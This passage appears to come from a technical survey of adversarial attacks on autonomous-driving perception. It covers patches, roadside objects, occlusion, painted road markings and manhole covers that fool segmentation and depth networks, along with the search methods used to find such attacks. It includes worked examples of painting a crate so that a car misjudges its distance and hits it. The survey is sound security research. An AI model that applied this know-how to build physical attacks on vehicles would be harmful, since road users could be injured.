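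In one experiment on images 1,024 pixels wide, Nakka and Salzmann allowed changes only beyond a minimum distance from any moving object. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a gap of 100 pixels would correspond to 3 m at a distance of 30 m. The table shows the share of targeted pixels that were labelled as background. The attack stopped once it had succeeded on 90% of them, so 90% is the highest possible score.

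| Network | No minimum distance | 50 pixels | 100 pixels | 150 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 64% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| DRN | 86% | 22% | 3% | 1% |
| DANet | 90% | 81% | 43% | 10% |
| PSPNet | 90% | 73% | 60% | 23% |
| PSANet | 90% | 71% | 65% | 47% |

FCN is an early fully convolutional network that makes little use of distant context, whereas PSANet connects every position in its feature grid to all the others. Nakka and Salzmann conclude that more accurate networks are more vulnerable, because accuracy and vulnerability both come from using context. Their figures link vulnerability more clearly to context than to accuracy. DANet was far more vulnerable than FCN, although their mean IoUs on unaltered images were almost the same (0.67 and 0.66).

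When the attack could change only 5% of the static pixels, it still succeeded on 44% of the targeted pixels in PSANet, compared with 1% in FCN. Nakka and Salzmann infer that a small sticker on a static surface could make moving objects disappear from the network's output. They did not print such a sticker, and they computed the pixel changes separately for each photograph. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) points out that noise of this type does not carry over to images taken from other angles or in other light. The test images also contained vehicles that together covered at least 8% of the picture, or about 42,000 pixels, so the results provide little evidence about a box of 280 pixels.

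Mirsky studied a remote patch, which is closer to something an attacker could print. The patch sits in one part of the image and makes the model assign a chosen class to a chosen region elsewhere, for example pavement in the middle of a road. In the basic set-up, the images were 480 pixels wide, the patch measured 80 × 80 pixels and the target region 20 × 20. An attack succeeded if the model assigned the chosen class to at least 80% of the target region. Mirsky excluded images where the target already had that class.

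The main findings concern size and position:

- For patches computed for a single image, about 60 to 75 pixels was the smallest effective width. Nearly all attacks succeeded at 100 pixels.
- The patch stayed highly effective until it had moved about 62% of the way from the image centre to the bottom right corner. For tree and sky, its effect then dropped sharply.
- The network would accept road almost anywhere below the horizon, but it rarely accepted a building at the top centre, where buildings seldom appear.

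The result for road matters most because a crate on the lane usually lies below the horizon, and road is the label that would hide it. However, Mirsky targeted fixed regions of the image whether or not they contained an obstacle.

Mirsky then trained patches over many images, positions and sizes, a technique called expectation over transformation. On new images, the tree patch succeeded about 98% of the time and the building patch about 25%, while the car patch hardly worked. The success rate fell when Mirsky applied the patches to 36 other networks without access to them; *IPatch* gives the rate as 11% to 37% in one place and at most 25.3% in another. The patches also caused conspicuous errors around themselves in the segmentation map, which software could use to detect the patches.

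PSPNet was among the most vulnerable networks in Nakka and Salzmann's experiment but the least susceptible design in Mirsky's. The type of attack may explain the difference. When Nakka and Salzmann trained one patch for all images and placed it in the centre, a patch covering 4% of the image changed 27% of PSPNet's labels but 70% of PSANet's. PSPNet's figure rose to 83% only when the patch covered 9% of the image. Mirsky's 80-pixel patch covered less than 4%, so PSPNet may resist a compact patch better than changes scattered over the whole scene.

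The survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) describes work by Nesti and colleagues, who tested patches on segmentation networks in the driving simulator CARLA and in the real world. The patches lowered accuracy but did not easily corrupt the segmentation, in contrast to results for classification and detection.

### Bins, benches and trees at the roadside

A plain bin also changes the context of everything around it, although its owner cannot tune thousands of pixel values. In *Natural Adversaries*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) investigated whether ordinary objects in permitted places are enough to make an automated car drive incorrectly. They tested a whole driving system, Baidu's Apollo 7.0, in the LGSVL simulator. Their search program, TrashFuzz, uses only objects such as bins, benches, trees and hydrants, without patches or unusual shapes.

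To keep the scenes realistic, Sun and colleagues derived 12 rules from Singapore's street and greenery guidelines and advice from three waste companies. Fixed objects must stand more than 0.6 m from a road with two or more lanes, and more than 10 m from a single-lane road. Trees must be at least 3 m from a lamp post. Bins must stay off the road, leave room on the footpath and be at least 0.5 m from other objects. When objects were placed at random, 56% of layouts with one object met all the rules, but only 1.6% of layouts with seven did.

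TrashFuzz describes each object by four values, namely its distance ahead of the car's starting point, its distance to the side, its rotation and its type. The search is black-box:

1. The program simulates a drive past a random permitted layout.
2. It changes one object at a time, discards layouts that break a rule, and simulates each of the others.
3. It measures how close the car came to breaking each traffic law. If the limit is 100 km/h and the car's top speed was 90, the margin is 10. A margin of zero or less counts as a violation.
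4. It builds the next layout on the change that affected a margin most.

Apollo violated 15 of the 24 Chinese traffic laws that the simulator could test. LawBreaker, an earlier tool that changes the behaviour of other vehicles and pedestrians, had found violations of 14. Sun and colleagues repeated each test case at least three times.

Sun and colleagues also divided the laws into 82 violation goals, each a distinct way of breaking a law. Apollo reached an average of 7 goals with no added objects, 13.25 with one and 19.75 with seven. The objects therefore seem to account for roughly half to two thirds of the total. Each search could use up to 620 simulations, but they do not say how many they ran without added objects. If they ran fewer, some of the increase may reflect more attempts.

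Many of the errors depended on the objects' relative positions. Apollo sometimes identified two bins close together as a single object, such as a vehicle, and merged a bin and a neighbouring bench into one unknown object. It also mistook individual bins for pedestrians or bicycles and waited for them to move. Most of the violations involved hesitation or failure to proceed, not aggressive driving.

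The most dangerous errors involved traffic lights. When a few objects were placed at particular points along the route, Apollo reported a green light whatever the real colour, and could run a red one. Sun and colleagues attribute this to an overloaded perception system, which is different from visual confusion and may depend on the computer. However, they ran Apollo on a separate machine and report an average delay below 0.1 seconds for its modules.

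In a separate test of perception, which is more relevant to missed obstacles, Apollo ignored a shopping trolley, a warning stand and a rubbish bag in at least some positions. It misclassified grey, yellow, blue and red bins but ignored none of them. Autoware, another driving system, also ignored or misclassified everyday objects in CARLA, but Sun and colleagues tested only its perception and did not run the full search on it.

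These results show that position alone can change how a driving system groups and classifies plain objects. They are weaker evidence about camera segmentation, because Apollo combines cameras with lidar and the experiments did not separate their effects. The placement rules also kept the bins off the road, so the search did not test whether a car would hit a bin in its lane.

### Objects that hide other objects

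An object can also cover something that the car needs to see. If it has width w and stands at distance c from the camera, then at a greater distance d it hides a strip of width

W = w · d / c

A bin 0.6 m wide and 10 m from the camera hides a 1.8 m width of the scene at 30 m, enough to cover a pedestrian or a crate. A segmentation network can label the bin perfectly without indicating what is behind it.

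An obstacle can hide more of a sign as the car gets closer. Suppose a person 0.5 m wide stands 2 m in front of a stop sign, directly in line with the camera. The person hides 0.54 m of the sign's width when the camera is 30 m from the sign, and 0.63 m when it is 10 m away.

*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, combined such obstructions with weather conditions in the CARLA simulator. It tested five object detectors, which draw a box around each object and give it a class and a confidence score. It did not test any segmentation networks.

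The simulated ego vehicle approached a stop sign at 30 mph (48 km/h). Vassilev and colleagues averaged the confidence of the five detectors and required it to reach at least 0.75 before the car came within 25.55 m of the sign, their estimate of its stopping distance on a dry road. They varied cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction over three levels each and combined these with four levels of obstruction, which gave 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios.

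The study used four levels of obstruction: a clear view, an ambulance that hid a little of the sign, an ambulance that hid more of it, and a fire engine. It presents the fire engine as the highest level of occlusion but describes it as parked behind the sign. A vehicle behind the sign changes the sign's background without hiding any of the sign, so this level belongs with the effects of contrast.

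Fog and a low sun were the most harmful weather settings. The table shows individual scenarios, most of which include the ambulance that hid more of the sign.

| Scenario | Mean confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which it reached 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day, no obstruction | above 0.75 | well before 25.55 m |
| Clear day, ambulance | about 0 | about 13.5 m |
| Rainy night, ambulance | about 0 | about 12.5 m |
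| Rainy day, ambulance | 0.05 | 11–12 m |
| Night with cloud, rain and fog, ambulance | about 0 | 11–12 m |

In these examples, the ambulance delayed recognition by more than 12 m, while bad weather added only another one to three metres. The ambulance probably blocked the view until the car had driven far enough to have a clear line of sight. Vassilev and colleagues chose the scenarios as illustrations, so the differences are not average effects. On the rainy night, confidence rose to 0.68 at 16.55 m and then fell to 0.55 three metres later.

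A second set of 1,056 scenarios added harsher weather and more obstructions, including trees, bushes and altered signs. In clear weather, a sign with changed contrast, texture and colour had a mean confidence of about 0.40 at the stopping distance, and the confidence remained unstable until the car was about 8 m away. Because all three properties changed together, this result does not isolate the effect of colour.

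Some detectors and segmentation networks share encoders, so fog, darkness and small visible fragments are likely to harm segmentation too. The distances do not apply to segmentation, because a detector has to recognise the sign, whereas a segmentation network might mark the visible part as some kind of obstacle without giving it the right class. CARLA's simplified weather and lack of motion blur also limit how well the figures apply to real cameras.

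Vassilev and colleagues had a human driver make two runs in a real vehicle towards a stop sign with a person standing partly in front of it. At 10 mph, confidence rose above 0.75 at about 28 m, dropped from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 m, and recovered at 7 m, just before the stopping distance of 6 m. At 25 mph, confidence was still zero at the stopping distance of 19 m and rose above 0.75 only at about 13 m. Because there was only one run at each speed, the difference may be due as much to where the person stood as to the speed.

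## How does an obstacle make a car misjudge distance?

A camera-based car can estimate an obstacle's distance from the size of its mask or the point where the mask meets the road. Alternatively, it can use a monocular depth network. Low contrast can make the mask inaccurate, while patterns and objects elsewhere in the scene can also affect a depth network's estimate. The geometry below applies to any object. Most attacks on depth networks use optimised patterns, but two of the studies in this section tested ordinary objects.

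### Distance from the base of the mask

On a flat road, nearer objects meet the ground lower in the image. If the camera looks parallel to the road from a height h, the line of sight to the base of an object at distance d drops by h over that distance. By similar triangles, the base appears y pixels below the horizon, where y/f = h/d. Hence

d = f · h / y

f is again the focal length in pixels, but h is now the camera's height in metres. With f = 1,000 and h = 1.5 m, an object whose base appears 50 pixels below the horizon is 30 m away.

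If the network labels the lowest 10 rows of the obstacle as road, the mask ends 40 pixels below the horizon and the estimated distance rises to 37.5 m. If the network instead adds 10 rows of shadow to the bottom of the mask, the mask ends 60 pixels below the horizon and the estimated distance falls to 25 m.

In general, losing Δy rows at the bottom causes an error of

Δd = f·h/(y − Δy) − f·h/y = d·Δy/(y − Δy)

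When Δy is much smaller than y, it barely affects the denominator. Dropping it there and replacing y with f·h/d gives

Δd ≈ d² · Δy / (f · h)

The error therefore grows with the square of the distance. The table shows the effect of losing 10 rows.

| True distance | Pixels from horizon to base | Estimate | Exact error | Approximate error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 150 | 10.7 m | 0.7 m | 0.7 m |
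| 30 m | 50 | 37.5 m | 7.5 m | 6 m |
| 60 m | 25 | 100 m | 40 m | 24 m |
| 100 m | 15 | 300 m | 200 m | 67 m |

The approximation becomes inaccurate when the missing rows make up a large part of y. If the mask ends at the horizon, the exact formula gives an infinite distance. Both formulas also assume a flat road and a known horizon. If braking tips the camera down by half a degree, everything in the image moves up by about 9 pixels. Software that still uses the old horizon would place the obstacle at 36 m instead of 30 m.

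The error has an upper limit for a low obstacle, but not for a van that reaches above the horizon. The top edge of a half-metre crate 30 m away lines up with the road at 45 m, so the estimate can reach at most 45 m before the mask disappears altogether.

An attacker could use paint to cause an error that persists as the car approaches. Suppose the lowest 0.3 m of the crate matches the road and the network labels that strip as road. The mask then ends 0.3 m above the ground, and the estimate is d × 1.5/(1.5 − 0.3), or 1.25 times the true distance, whether the car is 30 m or 10 m away. A fixed pixel error, such as one caused by a coarse grid, matters less as the car gets closer. The calculation assumes that the paint matches the road perfectly on camera, but changing light would often spoil the match.

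Engineers have long known about these sources of error. Stein, Mano and Shashua, in *Vision-based ACC with a single camera*, calculated how camera geometry limits the accuracy of distance estimates for adaptive cruise control. A patent application from Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance cameras, attributes the error mainly to mistakes in locating the object's bottom edge or the horizon, and to roads that are not flat (Stein, Ferencz and Avni, 2007, *Estimating distance to an object using a sequence of images*). Its method uses grey levels to separate road pixels from other pixels, and can find an object's bottom edge from its shadow.

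### Distance from a known size

If an object's true height H is known, software can estimate its distance with the pinhole relation d = f·H/p, where p is the height of the mask in pixels. If the mask loses Δp rows, the error is approximately d²·Δp/(f·H). This formula uses the object's height instead of the camera's, so the error is largest for low objects. The half-metre crate is about 17 pixels tall at 30 m. If its mask loses the lowest 10 rows, this method puts the crate at 75 m, while the estimate from the position of its base is 37.5 m. Losing rows at the top of the mask affects only the estimate from height.

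Stein and colleagues use width instead, which stays the same when the bottom of the mask disappears and depends much less on the camera's tilt. They smooth the object's estimated width over successive images with a Kalman filter, which combines a prediction from earlier images with each new measurement. They then calculate the distance from the smoothed width in metres and the current width in pixels. Smoothing removes random errors but not persistent ones. If the software first calculates the width from distances that are always 25% too long, the width will also be 25% too large, and so will the new distance estimate.

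Misclassifying an obstacle can cause an even larger error. If a network labels a crate 0.5 m wide as a car and the software assumes a width of 1.8 m, it will estimate that a crate 30 m away is 108 m away.

### The difference between missing and misplacing an obstacle

A missed obstacle has no mask and leaves no hole in the drivable area, so the planner has no distance to it. If an obstacle appears too far away, the planner still has a distance but overestimates the room for braking. Later images can correct this, unless the error persists at every distance. If an obstacle appears too near, the car may brake hard unnecessarily.

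Segmentation scores do not separate these cases well. A van 3 m tall covers 100 rows of the image at 30 m. If a network labels the bottom 10 rows as road and gets the rest right, the mask has an IoU of 0.9, but the distance estimated from its base is 25% too large. If the half-metre crate lost the same 10 rows out of its 17, the distance error would be the same, but the IoU would be only 0.4.

In a depth map, a missed obstacle looks like more road, because its pixels get the distances of the road surface that it hides.

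### How a depth network estimates distance

A depth network learns visual cues from its training images. Objects farther away usually appear smaller and closer to the horizon, road texture looks finer with distance, and the parallel edges of a lane converge. *How do neural networks see depth in single images?* (van Dijk and de Croon, 2019) tested which cues MonoDepth, an early depth network, used to estimate the distance to obstacles. The network was trained on KITTI, a widely used collection of driving images.

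To test MonoDepth, researchers cut cars out of KITTI images and pasted them into others at simulated distances of one to three times the original. When both the size and vertical position of the cars changed, the network's estimates stayed close to the correct distances. When only the vertical position changed, the network slightly overestimated the distance and its results varied more. When only the size changed, the estimated distance stayed the same. MonoDepth therefore relied mainly on where an object met the road, much like the formula d = f·h/y.

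It was also sensitive to camera tilt, as that formula is. When van Dijk and de Croon simulated tilt by cropping the images at different heights, the horizon in the depth map moved by only about 71% of the true shift, which changed the estimated distances to obstacles.

Van Dijk and de Croon also tested contrast and colour. When they pasted a fridge and a dog onto the road, the depth map showed flat road in their place. Adding a dark shadow underneath made both objects appear, although the fridge came out too short. Removing the middle of a car had little effect as long as its bottom and side edges remained. Even a plain black triangle appeared as an obstacle, at a distance that seemed to depend on the position of its lowest point.

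Hue had little effect on the network's accuracy. Its mean relative error over whole images was 12.4% with the original colours, 13.0% in greyscale, and 12.8% with false colours that kept the original brightness. Filling every object with the average colour of its class, which removed its texture, raised the error to 24.4%. These averages do not show how often the network missed an obstacle.

The results suggest that a weak bottom edge matters more than an unusual hue for a plain crate. If both the crate's side and the strip beneath it match the road in brightness, a network like MonoDepth may treat the crate as part of the road. The evidence comes from one network and, for unfamiliar objects, a handful of edited images.

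### A patch on the back of a car

The first of four attacks published between 2022 and 2024 placed an optimised patch on the object whose distance it was meant to change. Cheng, Liang and colleagues, in *Physical Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation with Optimal Adversarial Patches*, used a patch covering one ninth of a car's rear. They had white-box access to the depth networks and computed the patch in repeated rounds:

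1. The software gave the patch the look of dirt or rust and pasted it onto a photograph of the car.
2. It placed the car in a random road scene, varying its size, rotation, brightness and colour. The car's vertical position always matched its size, as the flat-road geometry requires.
3. The depth network estimated the distance of every pixel on the car.
4. The software adjusted the patch's pattern and position to increase these distances while keeping the patch small and natural in appearance.

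Earlier attacks tried to change the estimated depth only within the patch. Cheng and colleagues optimised the patch to change the estimated depth of the whole car, which raised the average error for MonoDepth2, a successor to MonoDepth, from 8.47 m to 14.95 m with the patch in a fixed position. Letting the software also choose the position raised the error to 16.84 m. Placement mattered even within the car's rear, where the average error ranged from 3.23 m to 14.95 m across nine fixed positions.

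These figures come from 100 KITTI scenes with the car 7 m from the camera. The error is how much the patch changes the network's estimate. It averaged 15.23 m for a second network, DepthHints, and 6.31 m for ManyDepth, which can use several successive images. If the estimates without the patch were close to 7 m, the patched car would appear 13 to 24 m away.

Cheng and colleagues attached a printed patch to a real car and recorded it on three driving routes. The mean distance error was 7.77 m with the patch and 0.64 m without it. They converted each depth map into a cloud of three-dimensional points and ran PointPillars, an object detector designed for lidar, on the result. PointPillars found the car in 90.7% of 1,291 images without the patch, but in only 5.16% of 1,278 images with it. The detector missed the car because the distorted distances no longer formed the shape of one.

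The field tests are strong evidence that an optimised pattern can still work after printing and in changing light, but the detector ran on recorded images and did not control a car.

### Ordinary objects beside the road

In *π-Jack*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues changed distance estimates without altering the target, by placing an everyday object, such as a pole, flag, ladder or rubbish bin, elsewhere in the scene. Their search is black-box, since it needs only the depth maps a network produces.

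The software first covers parts of an image with realistic filling to find which parts affect the target's estimated distance. It keeps only the places where an object could stand without breaking traffic rules. A particle swarm search then tests many positions and rotations at once and moves them towards the best results found so far. Each candidate's score is an average over five successive images and five lighting conditions.

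In 500 KITTI scenes with computer-generated objects, the target's estimated distance changed by an average of 14.75 m. The median effect was 25.77 m for flags, 21.10 m for barrier poles, 10.15 m for rubbish bins and 4.21 m for roadblocks. Zheng and colleagues suggest that long, thin objects blend in with distant trunks and buildings. The effect was roughly constant when the object stood 5 to 20 m from the camera, but could fall to a median of 3 m at 40 m.

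Zheng and colleagues also set up 200 real scenes with real objects, where the estimated distance changed by an average of 10.14 m. In one, a ladder made a tree appear closer. In another, a traffic sign hid the base of a tree, and the network placed the tree farther away. This resembles the loss of a mask's lowest rows, because the sign hid the point where the tree met the ground.

The search maximises the change in estimated distance, whether the target appears closer or farther away. An attacker who wants a car to hit something needs the target to appear farther away, but the average also includes targets that appeared closer. The average also counts every pixel of the original target region, including those the new object covers, where a shorter distance would be correct. Many of the targets were trees and buildings, and it is hard to judge how serious a change of 14 m is without their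 true distances. For vehicles, the median change was 11.18 m.

Even so, this is the most direct evidence that the position of an ordinary object can disturb a depth network. Zheng and colleagues chose objects partly for their shape and texture and did not vary the colour of a single object, so their results do not show the effect of colour alone.

### Patterns on the road surface

A pattern on the road can change the estimated distance of any obstacle that appears behind it. In *Beware of Road Markings*, Liu, Wu and colleagues measured how strongly each pixel influenced an object's estimated distance in eight depth networks, five of them vision transformers. The road close to the object had a large influence in all eight. They think the networks use the lane's converging edges and constant width as a scale. Another possible reason is that the networks use that part of the road to locate the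 object's base, as MonoDepth did.

Liu and colleagues designed patches that resemble road markings. Each was as wide as the lane, about 4.5 m long, and ended at the foot of a car, pedestrian or roadblock about 12 m away. They optimised the patches with white-box access and tested them on KITTI scenes with pasted obstacles. Their measure, the mean relative shift ratio, is

ξ = (sum of changes in depth) / (sum of original depths)

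where both sums run over the obstacle's pixels. A value of 1 means that the estimated distance has doubled.

The average over the eight networks was 1.507. At that value, an obstacle 12 m away would appear to be about 30 m away, if a network's output is proportional to distance. One network with a value of 4.488 raises the average considerably. The median is about 1.02, which would make the obstacle appear to be about 24 m away, and the least affected network had a value of 0.313, or about 16 m.

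The patches also worked on types of obstacle not used to design them. They did not work on other networks, where the values were close to zero even with three techniques meant to help patches work across networks. The physical test used a printed road, a printed patch and a toy car at a scale of about 1:50. MonoDepth2 had a value of 1.088 in this test, compared with 1.868 for cars in the edited photographs. It remains uncertain how a full-size marking would perform on a real road.

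The fourth attack makes the road look like a nearby obstacle. *Adversarial Manhole* (Suryanto, Adiputra and colleagues, 2024) optimised the pattern on a manhole cover to fool a depth network and a segmentation network at the same time. One part of the optimisation rewarded short distance estimates for the cover, and another rewarded labelling it as something other than road, such as a wall, person or vehicle.

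In images from the CARLA simulator, the pattern made MonoDepth2 misjudge distances on the cover by an average of 43%. An error of that size would make a cover 2.2 m away appear about 1.25 m away. The affected area was more than twice the size of the cover. DDRNet, the segmentation network, labelled 96% of the cover's pixels as an obstacle. Ordinary manhole covers changed the estimated distances by 3–4% and caused no segmentation errors.

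Suryanto and colleagues also optimised a separate pattern against each network. The pattern for the depth network caused no segmentation errors, and the pattern for the segmentation network changed the estimated distances by only 5%. A successful attack on one network may therefore not affect the other, so the car could detect a conflict between them.

The attack's range was very short. Suryanto and colleagues optimised the cover for distances of 1.8 to 2.6 m. In a simulated approach, it began to affect the depth network at 2.4 m and the segmentation network at 2.2 m. They did not test a printed cover.

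The table sets out how the four attacks differ.

| Attack | What the attacker adds | Attacker's access | Intended error | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Patch on a car | White-box | Too far | 6.3–16.8 m, with the car at 7 m |
| Zheng and colleagues | Ordinary object nearby | Black-box | Either direction | 14.75 m, at various distances |
| Liu and colleagues | Marking in front of an obstacle | White-box | Too far | 151% increase |
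| Suryanto and colleagues | Manhole cover | White-box | Too near | 43% relative error |

All four studies tested MonoDepth2, DepthHints and ManyDepth, which date from 2019 to 2021, and only Liu and colleagues added newer designs. Their results do not show that newer networks are reliably safer. Depth Anything, from 2024, had a shift of about 50%, less than the older three, but the most vulnerable of the eight networks was also a recent transformer. We cannot tell from these attacks how well the networks in today's cars would resist similar patterns.

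### A fixed pattern that creates apparent motion

Some driving systems estimate a three-dimensional box around each vehicle instead of a distance for every pixel. In May 2026, *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* by Ju, Zhang and colleagues described an attack that shifts this box. They covered a vehicle's body with an optimised pattern that looks different from different angles. As another car drives past, its changing view makes the box drift towards that car's path, although the pattern never changes.

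The attack aims at a steady drift because driving systems combine detections from several images and can discard isolated errors. Ju and colleagues optimised the pattern over three successive images. If d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the box's displacements in those images, the optimisation tries to maximise

(d₁ + d₂ + d₃) − λ[(d₂ − d₁ − s)² + (d₃ − d₂ − s)²]

The first part rewards a large displacement. The second, weighted by λ, penalises any increase between images that differs from a chosen step s. Other terms keep the box's size and confidence close to normal so the vehicle remains detectable.

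Ju and colleagues rendered the pattern onto vehicles in recorded scenes from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and tested three camera-based detectors. On scenes not used to design the pattern, the average displacement grew from 0.12 m in the first image to 0.29 m in the second and 0.52 m in the third. The largest average for any combination of detector and vehicle type was 0.70 m, in the third image. When they designed and tested a pattern on the same scenes, the displacement in the third image averaged 0.89 m.

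These shifts are much smaller than those in the attacks on depth maps, but they can look like a vehicle starting to change lanes. Ju and colleagues fed the boxes into two sets of tracking, prediction and planning software. They counted an attack as successful if the planner commanded braking of at least 3 m/s². On new scenes, this happened in 55.3% of cases with one set and 62.2% with the other. The highest rate, 87.5%, came from only eight scenes, which had also been used to design the pattern.

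The attack did not transfer well between detectors, producing a displacement of at most 0.13 m on a detector it was not designed for. Ju and colleagues did not paint a real vehicle or let the braking change later images. A crate in a single colour would look much the same from every angle, apart from changes in light, so an attacker could do little to create this kind of apparent motion with it.

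## How are harmful combinations of colour and position found?

Researchers treat the choice of colour and position as an optimisation problem. A program proposes an obstacle, measures how badly the network or the car handles it, and uses the result to choose the next one. Almost all published searches of this kind concern flat road markings or optimised patches. A non-exhaustive literature search, using several wordings, found no study that varies a solid obstacle's colour and position together and measures the effect on camera segmentation. The closest work varies the colour and placement of rectangles painted on the road, and targets a network that steers the car directly.

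Few physical attacks target segmentation. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) suggests that researchers may have neglected them because segmentation resembles object detection and because attacks on whole driving systems drew more interest. Guesmi and colleagues add that segmentation is hard to attack because the network gives every pixel its own label.

### The search problem

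A plain crate has three colour values, c = (red, green, blue), and a position p, which might consist of its distance along the lane, its distance from the lane's centre and its rotation. The search looks for the c and p that

maximise (1/F) · Σ L_f(c, p)

F is the number of camera frames that show the crate as the car approaches. L_f is the loss, a number that grows with the harm done in frame f. The colour must be one that paint can produce, and the position must be one where the crate can stand.

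The program has to vary colour and position together because the best colour depends on the place. Suppose a road has a stretch of dark asphalt and a stretch of pale concrete, and a network misses the following shares of a crate's pixels:

| Crate | On asphalt | On concrete |
|---|---|---|
| Dark grey | 40% | 10% |
| Pale grey | 5% | 70% |

A search that starts with the dark crate on asphalt and changes one thing at a time gets stuck there. Painting the crate pale lowers the loss to 5% and moving it to concrete lowers the loss to 10%, so the search rejects both changes and never tests the pale crate on concrete. TrashFuzz, the search program from *Natural Adversaries*, varied the position and type of roadside objects but had no separate setting for colour.

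A sum over all the crate's pixels across all frames would mostly measure the last few metres, because the crate covers 36 times as many pixels at 10 m as at 60 m. The formula above gives each frame equal weight if L_f is a share of the crate's pixels in that frame.

### Missed pixels, distance error or collision

For segmentation, the simplest loss is the share of the obstacle's pixels that the network labels as road. This share changes in jumps, because a pixel whose probability of being road rises from 30% to 45% may keep its old label. Gradient-based methods therefore use the probabilities instead. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* (2017) averages a classification error over all pixels. To make one class disappear, it replaces that class's labels in the target with the nearest labels from other classes, as Nakka and Salzmann later did.

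A loss based on distance could be the relative error (d̂ − d)/d, where d̂ is the estimated distance and d the true one. This error is undefined in frames where the system misses the obstacle completely, so the program needs an extra rule for those frames. A loss based on collisions measures the outcome that matters most, but it requires a closed-loop test for every proposal.

These losses can favour different obstacles. Take two half-metre crates that a camera sees from 60 m to 10 m away:

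- The network misses crate A completely until the car is 25 m away, then segments it perfectly. It therefore misses 70% of the crate's pixels, averaged over equally spaced frames.
- The network always labels the lowest 0.3 m of crate B as road. It misses 60% of the pixels, and with the camera 1.5 m above the road, the estimated distance is always 25% too long.

Suppose the car needs 20 m to stop and starts braking at the last possible moment. It stops before reaching crate A. For crate B, it brakes when the estimated distance is 20 m but the true distance is 16 m, so with constant braking it hits the crate at about 45% of its original speed. The missed-pixel loss ranks A as more harmful, although only B causes a collision. A more cautious planner might avoid both crates.

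Collisions are hard to optimise for directly because most proposed combinations of colour and position cause none. These all score zero, so the program cannot rank them by how close they came to causing a collision. Researchers therefore use a substitute measure that changes gradually, such as the smallest gap between the car and the obstacle.

### Grid search and Bayesian optimisation

Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, compared losses and black-box search methods in the CARLA simulator. They painted black lines on the road and varied their position, rotation and, for parallel pairs, the gap between them, but not their colour. They attacked two end-to-end networks, which turn a camera image directly into steering, throttle and braking without producing segmentation masks.

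Grid search tries every combination of a fixed set of values. It is simple and covers the whole space evenly, but the number of drives multiplies with each added quantity. Boloor and colleagues needed about 375 drives for a single line, 1,440 for two parallel lines and 12,960 for two lines at independent angles. They reported a search time of around 45 days for the last case in one driving scenario. At their stated 20 to 40 seconds per drive, it would take only three to six days, so the 45 days may include other delays. Searching six quantities for a crate, with ten values each, would take a million drives, or almost a year at 30 seconds per drive.

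Bayesian optimisation uses earlier results to decide what to try next. It fits a statistical model called a Gaussian process, which predicts a mean loss μ and an uncertainty σ for every untested proposal. The model assumes that similar proposals have similar losses, so σ is small near proposals that the program has already tested. If y is the highest loss so far, the program next tests the proposal with the greatest expected improvement:

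EI = (μ − y)·Φ(z) + σ·φ(z), where z = (μ − y)/σ

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and φ is the normal density. Suppose the best loss so far is 10. A proposal with μ = 9 and σ = 0.5 has an expected improvement of only 0.004, because under the model its loss is unlikely to exceed 10. A proposal with μ = 8 and σ = 3 has an expected improvement of 0.45. The program tests the second proposal, although its predicted loss is lower, because its actual loss could be much higher.

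Boloor and colleagues ran this method for 1,000 drives per scenario. They fitted the model to the first 400, which were random, and used the formula to choose the other 600. On left turns, right turns and straight roads, the method found more distinct successful patterns than grid or random search did in the same number of drives.

They also compared three losses. The first was the sum of the steering angles while the lines were in view. The second was the distance between the car's path and its normal path. The third was the sum of the absolute differences between the steering angles with and without the lines. The table shows the share of drives in which the car entered the opposite lane, left the road or crashed.

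| Loss | Left turn | Straight road | Right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of steering angles | 82% | 1% | 28% |
| Distance from normal path | 35% | 76% | 43% |
| Absolute steering differences | 99.8% | 77% | 100% |

On the straight road, the sum of steering angles failed because the car's corrections cancelled out its swerves. A swerve of 10 degrees to the left followed by 10 degrees to the right adds up to zero, but the absolute differences add up to 20. Once Bayesian optimisation finds a harmful pattern, it tests many similar ones, so the percentages do not mean that almost any line works.

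With the absolute differences, 95% of the right-turn drives ended in a collision, compared with none of the left-turn drives, where the car only entered the opposite lane. Boloor and colleagues examined which image features activated the network and think that it responded to the lines partly as if they were a kerb or barrier of the kind present in left turns during training. Similar learned associations can affect segmentation.

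Two later works use the method for other purposes. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) searches for at least one example of each type of failure found in a larger set of simulations, but is limited to a tenth as many simulations. It does not estimate how probable those failures are. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) addresses that question by directing its sampling towards likely failures.

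*PHANTOM* (Shuvo and Hossain, 2025) combines the two search methods. It distorts a picture of a vehicle so that, when laid flat on the road, the vehicle appears to stand upright from one camera height and distance. A coarse grid search over viewing distance, width and apparent height finds promising versions, and Bayesian optimisation refines them. The search is limited to printable colours but does not look for the best one. The attack makes object detectors find a vehicle where there is none, rather than hiding a real obstacle.

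### Gradients through recorded video

A gradient shows how much the loss would change if each quantity changed slightly, so the program can adjust all of them at once. An ordinary simulator does not supply gradients. Yang, Boloor and colleagues (2020), in *Finding Physical Adversarial Examples for Autonomous Driving*, got around this by drawing coloured rectangles into recorded video with a formula simple enough to differentiate. They needed white-box access to the steering network, which they took from CARLA. For each scenario, their method works as follows:

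1. The car drives the road four times without any pattern. One drive follows the network's normal commands, and the other three add small random changes, which supply views from slightly different paths.
2. Calibration drives with marked points show where each spot on the road appears in each frame. Further drives with large coloured areas show how the camera records each paint colour.
3. The program draws the rectangles into the recorded frames and runs the steering network on them.
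4. It calculates gradients for the rectangles' colour, width, length, sideways offset and rotation, and changes these to increase the difference in steering.
5. After 250 rounds from each of four random starts, it runs a closed-loop test of the best pattern in the simulator.

The value of a pixel in step 3 is

I = (1 − V) · I₀ + V · (C·x + b)

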